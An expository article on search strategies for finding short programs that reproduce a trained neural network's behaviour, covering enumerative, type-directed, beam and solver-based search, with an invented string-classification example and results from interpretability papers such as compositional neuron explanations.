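# Search strategies for finding programs that explain a trained neural network

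## Searching for a program that matches a trained network

A neural network is a function with numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs suit a task. Anyone who has the network can run it on an input and see the answer, but training does not produce a readable rule for those answers. One way to find a rule is to search for a short computer program that gives the same answers and offer it as an explanation. The target network is the network, or the part of it, being studied. A candidate program is one that the search has produced and is testing.

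The methods come from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a statement of what they should do. According to *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026), that statement can take the form of formal rules, pairs of inputs and outputs, demonstrations, instructions in ordinary language or rewards. Researchers often restrict the search to programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with building blocks for one kind of task. Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* gives an example from the study of laboratory mice, where the DSL has operations that extract distances and accelerations from tracking data. One program in that language labels a moment as "sniffing" if two mice are close together or if their accelerations differ little. It reached an accuracy of 0.87 on human-labelled data, compared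 with 0.89 for a neural network. The search could not have found a rule that needed a measurement outside the DSL.

### How this differs from programming by example

In programming by example, a user supplies a few input-output pairs and wants a program that fits them and also does the right thing on new inputs. Examples are scarce because a person has to write them. A trained network can supply many more, since running it on any input produces an output. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) searched for finite automata that match networks trained to classify strings. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. They could easily label any string with the network, but they judged that deciding whether a proposed automaton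 and the network agree on every possible string was likely to be intractable. They used an approximate check instead, which is the basis of the counterexample loop in a later section.

A user who writes examples also tends to have something simple in mind, so a short program that fits them probably exists. A trained network may have no such program. Writing out its arithmetic as code always gives an exact program, but one that is no easier to read than the network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) proved a more specific result for GPT-2-style transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If one normalisation step in the network behaves linearly, the transformer translates exactly into a program in their language, D-RASP, but the program's size grows exponentially with the transformer's. They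 then pruned the program. For small transformers that kept working on inputs longer than those in training, this often left a short program, such as one that counts brackets. Pruning did not succeed for transformers that failed on longer inputs.

Weiss and colleagues also had difficulty with a network they trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, their method proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

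Because the network's function may have no exact form in the DSL, the search usually aims for the DSL program whose behaviour comes closest, which Chaudhuri calls distillation. Another option is to change the network. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose attention layers can only fetch single values and whose remaining layers do small pieces of arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. After training, they read Python programs off it. This method can produce a program for a task, but we learn little from it about a network already trained in the ordinary way.

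Irregular behaviour also complicates the search. A language model that samples its output can give different answers to the same question, and a network can follow a rule over most of its range but not all of it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of hidden functions with such irregularities built in, though most of the functions are ordinary code rather than trained networks. The benchmark adds random noise to 15% of the numeric functions, overwrites part of the range of another 15%, and approximates a further 15% with a small trained network.

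### An invented example

The following network is invented, and it serves as the running example from here on. It reads strings of the letters a and b, of length 0 to 10, and accepts or rejects each one. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 such strings. The network accepts a string when the number of a's is even, except on 20 strings, where it gives the opposite answer. (The closest real case is one of the networks of Weiss and colleagues, which learned to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Their method recovered the rule in under two seconds.)

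The DSL for the example contains:

- six leaves: count_a, count_b, length, 0, 1 and 2
- five binary operators: +, mod (the remainder after division), =, less-than and "and"
- one unary operator: "not"

A program's size is the number of symbols in it, excluding brackets. The even-number rule is (count_a mod 2) = 0, which has size 5. It agrees with the network on 2,027 of the 2,047 strings, or 99.0%. For comparison, the program 0 = 0, which accepts every string, agrees on about half.

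Do the 20 exceptions belong in the explanation? The DSL settles part of this before any search begins. Its programs have access only to how many a's and b's a string contains, so they must treat "ab" and "ba" alike. If the exceptions lie scattered, a few among many strings with the same counts, then no program in this DSL can beat 99.0%, and the five-symbol rule is the best available. But suppose the 20 exceptions were exactly the strings with three a's and three b's, of which there happen to be 20. Then a perfect program exists:

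not (((count_a mod 2) = 1) and not ((count_a = count_b) and (length = 2 + 2 + 2)))

This program has size 19. Someone who wants to predict the network's answer on a typical string gains one percentage point of accuracy from the extra 14 symbols, and probably prefers the short rule. Someone who is checking the network for faults is most interested in exceptions such as "25.net". Anyone who chooses to report the short rule should, to be honest, also state how often it agrees with the network and list any exceptions the search has found.

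### Measuring the match

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the program and network give the same output. Agreement depends on how the inputs are drawn, even when the program and network stay the same. A uniform draw over the 2,047 strings picks a string of length 10 half the time, because half of them have that length. Another method picks a length first, with each length equally likely, and then a random string of that length. Under this method, the rule's agreement rises to 99.8% if all 20 exceptions have length 10, but falls to 94.3% if all 20 have length 5.

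Huang and colleagues use a strict form of agreement for transformers that make a prediction at every position of a sequence. An input counts as a match only if the program's top prediction equals the network's at every position scored during training. They call a program faithful if it matches on at least 90% of inputs. In the invented example, a 90% threshold would allow 204 exceptions.

When longer programs can always buy a little more agreement, the search needs an exchange rate. One method in Chaudhuri's survey, NEAR, gives every grammar rule in the DSL a cost and looks for the program that minimises

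(total cost of the rules used) + (probability of a wrong output on a random input).

NEAR measures the error against labels in a dataset, but the same sum works with a network's outputs in place of the labels. In the three-a's-and-three-b's version of the example, the search selects the 19-symbol program only if the penalty per symbol is less than about 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points of agreement. The person running the search sets this penalty, since nothing about the network determines it.

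Exact agreement is too harsh for numerical outputs, where a program can be off in the fourth decimal place and still be right for every practical purpose. Schwettmann and colleagues use a normalised squared error,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where f is the hidden function, g is the candidate and x runs from −128 to 128. They count a value below 0.1 as success. Dividing by the average of f(x)² stops functions with large outputs from looking worse than functions with small ones. The averaging can hide a local fault, though. Take a function that returns |x| everywhere except between 0 and 20, where it returns 64. The candidate |x| misses that fault entirely, has an error of about 0.04 and passes. For functions on strings, the benchmark demands exact matches on ten test inputs. In the invented example, ten randomly drawn strings would miss all 20 exceptions about nine times in ten.

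Some targets produce patterns. An attention head is a component of a transformer that, for each token (a word or piece of a word), spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens from which the model may draw information. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write programs that reproduce these tables of weights, and scored them by intersection over union (IoU):

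IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â).

Here A is the head's weight for a pair of tokens, Â is the program's, and the sums run over all pairs. For example, if for one token a head puts 0.8 on the first token of the sentence and 0.2 on the previous one, while the program puts all its weight on the first, the overlap is 0.8, the combined extent is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the IoU is 0.67.

Whether an IoU of 0.67 is good enough depends on what the rest of the model does with the weights. Hayes and colleagues therefore also ran the model with the program's table in place of the head's, and measured how much worse it became at predicting text and answering questions. This test needs a control, because a model can often lose a head without much harm, and in that case a harmless replacement isn't evidence for the program. In TinyLlama, one of the models they studied, switching heads off did no more damage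 than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads had been switched off or replaced.

### The same answers from a different computation

A program that passes all of these tests may still compute its answers differently from the network. In the invented DSL, for example, (count_b mod 2) = (length mod 2) accepts exactly the same strings as (count_a mod 2) = 0 without ever counting an a. Queries to the network can't distinguish the two programs, so the only reason to prefer one is that (count_a mod 2) = 0 is two symbols shorter. The network might use neither method and instead flip a single internal switch at every a, or store a long list of answers.

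Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, constructed a case of this. The task was to decide whether a sequence of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the sequence and two that look for duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored at least 96%, so one short program describes the behaviour of them all fairly well. To tell the procedures apart, they had to compare the networks' internal representations. On their similarity score, where 1 means that two networks cannot be told apart by their representations, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting procedures.

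Networks trained in the ordinary way show the same gap. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", keeping only the prompts that the models got right. The program x − y therefore matches the models perfectly on the subtraction prompts, but the researchers found no procedure for subtraction inside the models. Instead, individual neurons respond to rough patterns, such as subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and each makes the model more likely to give an answer that fits its pattern. In Llama3-8B, they classified 91% of the most important neurons for each operation as rules of thumb of this kind. The combined effect of many such neurons is usually the right answer. When it isn't, there is no reason to expect the wrong answers to follow a short rule, so this is another way a network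 can lack a short program that matches it.

An obvious response is to require evidence from inside the network. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) takes a step in that direction by synthesising programs from execution traces, the sequences of states a computation passes through, rather than from final outputs alone. Internal evidence rules out some programs, but it may still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and found 85 sub-networks that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Two different algorithms for XOR also passed a test that alters the network's internal states and checks that the algorithm responds in the same way.

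Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. This position suits program search well. A program found from the network's outputs supports claims about its behaviour on the input distribution used in the test. Claims about its mechanism need separate evidence.

### Kinds of search budget

A search can limit the number of candidates it tries, the inputs it runs through the network, the checks for a counterexample (an input on which candidate and network differ), the tokens a language model reads and writes, the money spent, or the time taken. Hayes and colleagues tried fewer than 4,000 candidates to build a library of 1,664 programs, one for each attention head in four models. This used roughly 35 million input tokens and 3.5 million output tokens, and cost about $150, or nine cents per head. Weiss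 and colleagues limited the time to 30 seconds for some networks and 400 for others, and took the last automaton proposed when time ran out. A search that stops at such a limit may miss a better program.

The target determines whether the search is limited first by the number of candidate programs or by the compute needed to check them. In the invented example, 2,047 runs of the network label every possible input, and comparing a candidate with those labels then takes very little compute. The main limit is the number of candidates, which grows very quickly with program size. If the strings can be up to length 30, there are over two billion of them. The rule still has only five symbols, but checking it against every string now takes over two billion runs of the network.

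## Enumerating programs in order of size

Once the network has labelled all the strings in the invented example, the search needs candidate programs to compare with those labels. The simplest way to produce them is enumerative search, which writes out every program in the DSL from the smallest upwards. If any program matches the network perfectly, the first match found is one of the shortest.

### Building from the bottom up

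Bottom-up enumeration starts with the leaves of the language and combines them into larger expressions. In the example DSL it works like this:

1. List the expressions of size 1, which are the six leaves.
2. For each larger size in turn, put "not" in front of every expression that is one symbol smaller. Also join every pair of smaller expressions with each of the five binary operators, if the sizes of the pair add up to one less than the new size.
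3. Run each new expression on all the test inputs and record its outputs.
4. If an earlier expression gave the same outputs on every test input, throw the new one away.
5. Compare the outputs with the network's labels and remember the best match so far.

Ignoring step 4 for the moment, the number of expressions of size s is

N(s) = N(s − 1) + 5 × Σ N(i) × N(s − 1 − i),

where i runs from 1 to s − 2. There are 6 expressions at size 1, 6 at size 2, 186 at size 3 and 546 at size 4. At size 5, where the even-number rule (count_a mod 2) = 0 appears, there are 546 + 5 × (6 × 186 + 6 × 6 + 186 × 6) = 11,886. A computer gets through these quickly, but the number then grows roughly tenfold with each extra symbol. At size 17 there are about 1.3 × 10^16 expressions, and a search that ran a million of them a second would need more than 400 years for that size alone.

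Many of these expressions, including all six of size 2, are nonsense. Examples are "not 2" and "count_a and length". They fail when the search runs them, so it drops them at step 3. Type-directed search, described in the next section, never builds them.

Step 4 removes expressions that duplicate the output of earlier ones. Every letter is an a or a b, so count_a + count_b gives the same output as length on every string. The two expressions are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every test input in use. The search keeps length, which it found first. This loses nothing, because an operator uses only the values it receives. Replacing count_a + count_b with length in any larger program preserves its output and makes it two symbols shorter.

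Of the 36 sums of two leaves, only 13 give outputs that the search hasn't already produced. The other 23 are expressions like count_a + 0 and 1 + 1, or repeats of another sum with its leaves swapped. Dropping them saves more at larger sizes. The binary operators would put each of these sums into 60 expressions of size 5, so the search avoids 1,380 expressions of that size.

However, merging can discard an expression that the correct program needs if the test inputs don't distinguish it from another expression. Suppose every test string contained at most one a. Then count_a mod 2 would equal count_a on all the tests, so the search would merge the two and never build the even-number rule. It would return count_a = 0 instead, which passes every test but wrongly rejects "aa". Adding "aa" to the tests exposes the mistake, but the search then has to rebuild the expressions it discarded.

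### Starting from the top

Top-down search starts with a blank that stands for the whole program and fills it in step by step, first to `? = ?`, then to `(? mod ?) = ?`, and so on until no blanks remain. It can still go through programs in order of size. But a program with blanks doesn't run, so the search can't merge unfinished programs by comparing their outputs.

But the outermost part of the program is known early, and this sometimes limits what any completion can do. For example, every completion of the unfinished program `(count_a = 0) and ?` can accept only strings that contain no a. There are only 11 of these among the 2,047 strings, while the network accepts about a thousand. No completion can therefore agree with the network on much more than half of the strings, so the search can discard them all without building any.

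### When no program matches exactly

If the target is an ordinary program in the same DSL, the search can stop at the first perfect match. A network may have no perfect match, so the search needs another stopping rule.

One option is to score each program by adding a fixed penalty per symbol, as in the NEAR method described earlier, to its share of wrong answers, with lower scores being better. With a penalty of 0.01 per symbol, the even-number rule scores 5 × 0.01 + 0.0098 = 0.0598. A program of size 6 scores at least 0.06 even if it makes no errors, so the search can stop after size 5. With a penalty of 0.0005, the rule scores about 0.0123, and programs of up to size 24 could still beat it. The choice of penalty therefore also determines how long the search has to run.

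Another option is to calculate the highest agreement any program in the DSL could reach. In the example, there are 66 combinations of the numbers of a's and b's, and the best a program can do for each is give the network's more common answer. When the exceptions are scattered, this gives the 99.0% ceiling from earlier, so the search can stop as soon as it finds the five-symbol rule.

If the exceptions are exactly the strings with three a's and three b's, the ceiling is 100% and the search has to continue. Replacing (length = 2 + 2 + 2) with (count_a = 1 + 2) shortens the perfect program given earlier from 19 symbols to 17, so an enumeration would find that version, or a shorter one, before it reached size 19. At a million programs a second, though, this would take longer than a human lifetime.

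Even if a search tolerates some error in the final program, it must merge only expressions whose outputs match exactly. The even-number rule and the perfect program agree on 99.0% of strings, so a search that merged expressions with nearly equal outputs would keep the short rule and lose the perfect program. The search also can't keep only the expressions that score well, because they may not be parts of a better program. Leaving the exceptions aside, the best program of size 3 is count_a = 2, with 58.0% agreement, and the best of size 4 is not (count_a = count_b), with 59.6%. Neither is part of the even-number rule, which first appears at size 5.

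### Formulas for single neurons

A single neuron in a real network is small enough for this kind of search. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Each of these neurons produces a map of activations, with one value for each region of the image. Mu and Andreas enlarged this map to the size of the image and counted the neuron as active on the pixels with the top 0.5% of its activations. People had already labelled the pixels of the test images with 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts of objects, colours and scenes.

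The candidate programs are logical formulas over these concepts, for example (water OR river) AND NOT blue. The search looks for the formula with the highest IoU between the pixels where it is true and the pixels where the neuron is active.

Plain agreement would be useless as a score here. The neuron is inactive on 99.5% of pixels, so a formula that is never true would agree with it on 99.5% of them but have an IoU of 0.

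Mu and Andreas described the task as program synthesis. They couldn't search all the formulas, so they used beam search. Their search starts with single concepts, extends the ten best formulas with every concept and operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length. The mean IoU was 0.059 for formulas with one concept and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula added pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, excluded football fields, and reached 0.17.

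These matches are still loose, since an IoU of 0.099 means that the neuron and the formula share only about a tenth of the pixels that either covers. Some of the mismatch may come from the vocabulary, which serves as the DSL. One neuron responded to vertical rails, but the labels had no such concept, so the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas manually checked the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while the other 31% included at least some unrelated concepts.

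*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of neurons, notes that the method needs images with labelled regions and applies mainly to convolutional neurons. Mu and Andreas also ran the search on a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They used a different set of concepts for this network, mostly facts such as "the second sentence contains the word *nobody*". Some of its neurons gave much better matches, including one with an IoU of 0.465 that was active when the second sentence contained "nobody" and a few other conditions held.

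A formula that matches a neuron well on a dataset may not be useful for predicting the network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises the language experiment for not validating how well grounded the rules are. The closest thing to such a test was a set of hand-made examples. In one, Mu and Andreas took a pair of sentences that the network handled correctly and changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The right answer became "neither", but the network answered "contradiction", as the formula and the neuron's connections suggested it would. This is decent evidence about that neuron, but they chose the examples themselves, so we can't tell how often such predictions fail.

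### A search that guarantees the best formula

Beam search may also miss better formulas, and for several years nobody knew how often it did. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured this by building a search that always finds the best one. They allowed three operators (OR, AND, and AND NOT), used each concept at most once, and added concepts one at a time, as in ((A OR B) AND C). With m concepts and formulas of up to n concepts, the number of formulas is

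Σ 3^(k − 1) × m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1), for k from 1 to n.

With 1,198 concepts and a maximum length of three, there are about 15 billion formulas. Scoring a formula means comparing it with the neuron at many pixels, and La Rosa and Gilpin calculate that scoring them all would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations in the setting of Mu and Andreas. They estimate that this would take about 400 million hours per neuron, but they seem to have multiplied the number of operations by the time needed to score a whole formula. In their tests, ordinary beam search scored about 54,000 formulas in 5,929 seconds. At that speed, scoring 15 billion would take around 54 years, which is still impractical.

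A six-pixel illustration in their paper shows how a beam can go wrong. The neuron is active on pixels 1 to 3, and three concepts, here called P, Q and R, cover the pixels marked 1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

A beam search that keeps one formula at a time picks Q, then Q AND P, which has an IoU of 2/3. Adding a third concept doesn't improve it. The best formula, (R AND NOT P) OR Q, covers pixels 1 to 4 and has an IoU of 3/4. A narrow beam misses it because its starting point, R AND NOT P, has an IoU of only 1/3 and isn't kept.

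To avoid this, the optimal search needs to know how good a formula could become after more concepts join it. La Rosa and Gilpin begin by splitting the IoU into parts. A pixel is "unique" if it carries exactly one concept label and "common" if it carries several. In the six-pixel case, pixels 3 and 4 are unique and the others are common. Then

IoU = (I_u + I_c) / (N + E_u + E_c),

where N is the number of pixels on which the neuron is active, I counts the active pixels that the formula covers, and E counts the inactive pixels that it covers. The subscripts stand for unique and common. For R, this gives (1 + 1) / (3 + 0 + 2) = 2/5.

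The split helps because the effect of each operator on unique pixels is certain. OR adds the unique pixels of both sides, AND removes them all, and AND NOT leaves those of the left side alone. Only the common pixels require a guess, since the search wants to avoid checking exactly where the labels overlap. For a formula L and a new concept k, simple counts give these limits in each image:

| New formula | I_c is at most | E_c is at least |
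|---|---|---|
| L OR k | the smaller of I_c(L) + I_c(k) and N_c | the larger of E_c(L) and E_c(k) |
| L AND k | the smaller of I_c(L) and I_c(k) | E_c(L) + E_c(k) − S_c, or 0 if that is negative |
| L AND NOT k | the smaller of I_c(L) and N_c − I_c(k) | E_c(L) − E_c(k), or 0 if that is negative |

N_c is the number of common pixels where the neuron is active, and S_c is the number where it is inactive. Dividing the highest possible I by the lowest possible E gives an upper bound on the IoU. To cover concepts that the search might add later, the bound uses the most favorable counts that any concepts in the dataset could supply.

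In the six-pixel case, P OR Q covers the active pixels 1 and 2 and the inactive pixels 4, 5 and 6. AND could at best keep the two active pixels and remove all three inactive ones, for an IoU of 2/3. OR could at best add pixel 3 while keeping the inactive ones, for 3/6. AND NOT can't remove pixel 4, which belongs to Q alone, so it can reach at most 2/4. Once the search has found a formula with an IoU of 3/4, it can drop P OR Q and every formula that starts with it.

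The full algorithm keeps unfinished and finished formulas in a queue, with the highest upper bound first. It starts with bounds that are quick to compute from totals over the whole dataset. When a formula reaches the front, the algorithm computes a tighter bound image by image and puts the formula back in the queue. If the formula reaches the front again and has room for more concepts, the algorithm extends it in every allowed way. If the formula is finished, the algorithm computes its exact IoU and uses the exact counts to correct the bounds of formulas that share its parts. The algorithm also tracks lower bounds and drops any formula whose upper bound falls below the best IoU already guaranteed. Since the upper bounds are never too low, it can't drop the best formula.

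La Rosa and Gilpin timed this on 50 neurons of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of five. The averages per neuron were:

| Labelled images | Concepts | Overlapping labels | Optimal search | Ordinary beam | Beam guided by the new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | no | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| ADE20K | 847 | no | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 1,198 | often | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

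On Broden, the optimal search computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron, but it had to estimate bounds for about 128 million. It took 5,768 seconds per neuron, as long as ordinary beam search and much longer than a beam search with good bounds. At that rate, searching all 512 neurons of the layer one after another would take about 34 days. An earlier guided beam search, from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), took 102 seconds on Broden, but its guarantee covers only formulas that the beam can reach.

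With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. The headline figure that 10–40% of beam-search explanations are suboptimal is based on these results. But some of these formulas have the same IoU as the optimal one and differ only in how they connect the concepts. Excluding these formulas, the shares are about 7%, 23% and 28%.

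Beam search lost little IoU, so it is adequate for anyone who only wants a high-scoring formula. Among the neurons where the two searches disagreed, the other search raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161. Averaged over every neuron in the layer, the gain would be less than 0.001 in each network.

The explanation can change much more than its score. For one ResNet-18 neuron, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045, while the best formula was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with 0.051. Someone reading the beam search formula would expect the neuron to respond to lamps anywhere. In 73% to 93% of the disagreements, depending on the network, the two formulas involved different concepts. When formulas with such different meanings score almost the same, even the optimal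 one deserves some caution, because a slightly different set of images might put another formula first.

The cases with equal IoU raise a similar problem. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search described it as "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so the two formulas are observationally equivalent on it. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first suggests that the neuron excludes ball pits in dining rooms, which no image tests. Their preference seems sensible, but it can't be based on IoU, which is the same for both formulas.

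The guarantee covers only the formulas that the rules allow. The rules add concepts one at a time, so they can't produce formulas such as (A AND B) OR (C AND D). The search also slows down when no formula matches the neuron well, when formulas get longer, or when few pixels are unique. La Rosa and Gilpin expect the last problem on Mu and Andreas's language data. They tested only convolutional image networks, so it is still unknown how much beam search loses on language models.

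### Leaving the choice to a solver

All of these searches build candidates and score them, even if they discard many in groups. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead described the whole problem in logic and gave it to a general-purpose solver. Their programs are decision diagrams, flowcharts that check a condition at each node and end in a label. The team first sampled inputs and recorded the black box's output for each.

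The solver handles weighted maximum satisfiability. It receives a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, some compulsory and some optional, with a weight on each optional one. It then searches for values that meet every compulsory condition and maximise the total weight of the optional conditions met. In the encoding of Torfah and colleagues, the variables record the question at each node and where each answer leads. The compulsory conditions ensure that the result is a proper diagram and determine which sampled inputs it labels correctly. The optional conditions add weight for each correctly labelled input, each unused node, and each use of a question that the user prefers.

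Each run of the solver produces one diagram, scored for accuracy and explainability. The algorithm then runs the solver again on diagrams with lower explainability, in case one is more accurate, and on diagrams with higher explainability. It continues until it has a diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores, meaning every pair where no diagram improves one score without worsening the other.

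The full list can contain programs that a score with a fixed penalty per symbol would never select. In the invented example, the four-symbol program not (count_a = count_b) is the best of its size, but no penalty makes it the overall winner, because it barely improves on size 3 and one more symbol raises the agreement from about 60% to 99%. Omitting this program does little harm, but in other cases a user may well want a compromise that a single combined score leaves out.

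One of the three targets was a decision tree with more than 800 nodes, rather than a neural network, that decides whether to trust an aeroplane's camera system while the plane taxies. The most accurate diagram that Torfah and colleagues show for it matched it on 94% of the sample and had an explainability score of 0.71. Another matched it on 90% and scored 0.89. According to that second diagram, the module trusts the camera in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. For most purposes, a rule that short seems worth losing four percentage points of accuracy.

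The other two targets were neural networks, one that approves or denies bank loans and one that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a problem. Both were small, with three to five hidden layers of 200 units each. The diagrams had a size of 7 and used at most six kinds of question. With samples of 333 to 365 inputs, the median time to find a diagram ranged from 1 to 9 seconds across the three targets, though the slowest took over six minutes. With 608 inputs, one diagram for the loan network took almost 22 minutes.

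As with any DSL, the search can find only explanations that can be built from the available questions. Torfah and colleagues created the training data for the loan network with a rule that mostly denied people aged 18 to 29, and also those aged 30 to 49 with an income below $6,000. The diagrams could divide ages only at 35 and 60, so none could have expressed this rule even if the network had learned it perfectly.

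This also weakens the statistical guarantee. The solver's results are optimal for the sample, and Torfah and colleagues used a standard bound to decide how many inputs make them nearly optimal for the whole black box. If some diagram matches the black box perfectly, then

log(|E| / δ) / ε

inputs are enough, where |E| is the number of possible diagrams, ε the allowed loss of accuracy and δ the chance of exceeding it. They set both ε and δ to 0.05. But the age divisions make a perfect diagram unlikely for the loan network, and the best diagram shown for the aeroplane module reached only 94%. Without a perfect diagram, the bound becomes

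2 log(2|E| / δ) / ε²,

which comes to roughly 14,000 to 15,000 inputs for the same three targets, about 40 times as many. The size of the logical problem grows in proportion to the sample, and Torfah and colleagues didn't test the solver on anything that large.

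## Narrowing the enumeration with types, learned probabilities and libraries

In the invented example, enumerating programs by size could take more than 400 years to reach the perfect 17-symbol program. Most of that work goes into expressions that are nonsense or use parts unrelated to the network's behavior. A search can avoid some of this work by building only expressions that make sense, trying more likely programs first, or adding building blocks that shorten the program it needs.

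### Filling typed holes

Type-directed search gives every expression a type, such as number or truth value, and builds only expressions in which each operator gets arguments of the types it accepts. In the example DSL, all six leaves are numbers. The operators + and mod turn two numbers into a number, = and less-than turn two numbers into a truth value, and "and" and "not" accept and return only truth values.

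The search proceeds like the top-down search described earlier, but each blank, or hole, has a type. It reaches the even-number rule like this:

1. The network accepts or rejects, so the program must return a truth value. Start with one hole of that type. No leaf fits it, so the only options are =, less-than, "and" and "not".
2. Choose =. This leaves two holes for numbers, and each can take one of the six leaves, + or mod.
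3. Put mod in the first hole. The program is now `(? mod ?) = ?`, and all three holes are for numbers.
4. Fill the holes with count_a, 2 and 0.

Without types, each hole would have 12 options. With them, a hole has either four or eight.

To see how much this saves, let A(s) be the number of well-typed number expressions of size s, and B(s) the number of well-typed true-or-false expressions. A(1) is 6 and B(1) is 0. For larger sizes,

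A(s) = 2 × Σ A(i) × A(s − 1 − i)

B(s) = B(s − 1) + 2 × Σ A(i) × A(s − 1 − i) + Σ B(i) × B(s − 1 − i),

where i runs from 1 to s − 2. The three terms of B(s) count the expressions that start with "not", the comparisons, and the expressions joined by "and".

| Size | All expressions | Well-typed and true-or-false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 186 | 72 | 39% |
| 5 | 11,886 | 1,800 | 15% |
| 7 | 974,706 | 58,824 | 6% |
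| 17 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^12 | 0.04% |

The share falls with size because a larger expression has more places where a part can fail to fit. At a million programs a second, enumerating programs of 17 symbols now takes about 56 days instead of 400 years, which is still a long time for such short programs.

Types don't narrow the search in a DSL with only +, multiplication and a few numerical functions, because every value is a number and so every expression is well-typed. Types would also no longer rule out any expressions in the example DSL if it followed Python's rules, which treat "true" as 1 in arithmetic and let "not" and "and" take numbers. All 11,886 expressions of size 5 would then be well-typed.

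Languages with lists, images or positions on a map have more types, so type rules exclude more combinations. A DSL designer can also split a type to exclude useless expressions. In the example, 18 of the 72 comparisons of size 3 compare two constants, as in 1 = 2. Giving counts and constants different types, and allowing only comparisons between a count and a constant, would remove all 18, but it would also remove count_a = count_b, which the perfect program uses.

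Bottom-up enumeration still needs to merge equivalent expressions when it uses types, because well-typed expressions can duplicate each other. Well-typed programs can also be useless, such as 0 = 0.

### Types in programs with neural parts

Types matter more when each candidate takes a lot of computation to test. *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) searches for programs that contain neural networks as parts. It proposes a program structure, then trains the networks inside it by gradient descent. Because every proposal needs training, the search can test only a few. The types record details such as the dimensions of an array, so the search can drop an unfinished program as soon as two parts have incompatible types.

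In one task, the input was a grid of pictures of speed-limit signs, and the output was the shortest-path distance to each square. HOUDINI's search found a program with the structure of Bellman-Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm. One trained network read the signs, and another approximated the step that updates the distances. Valkov and colleagues report that types made the search much faster. However, HOUDINI learns these programs from labelled data and doesn't explain a finished network, and the networks inside its programs are as hard to interpret as any others.

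NEAR, the method behind the "sniffing" program for mice, uses typed holes to judge unfinished programs. An unfinished program can't run, so NEAR fills each hole with a small neural network of the right type and trains the result, as Chaudhuri explains. A flexible network should do about as well as any code that could go in the hole, so if the error is still high, every completion of that program is probably poor. The unfinished program `(count_a = 0) and ?` from earlier would fail this test because its error would stay near one half. The estimate can be wrong if training goes badly, and the method only works with programs that gradient descent can train.

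We have very little direct evidence of how much types help when the target is a trained network. Valkov and colleagues measured the benefit for learning new programs. The experiment on game-playing agents described below used a typed language on trained networks, but all four methods worked in that language, so we can't tell from the results what the types contributed.

### Trying likelier programs first

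Types alone don't rank well-typed programs of the same size. A probabilistic grammar assigns a probability to each option for filling a hole, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. The search then tries programs from most to least probable.

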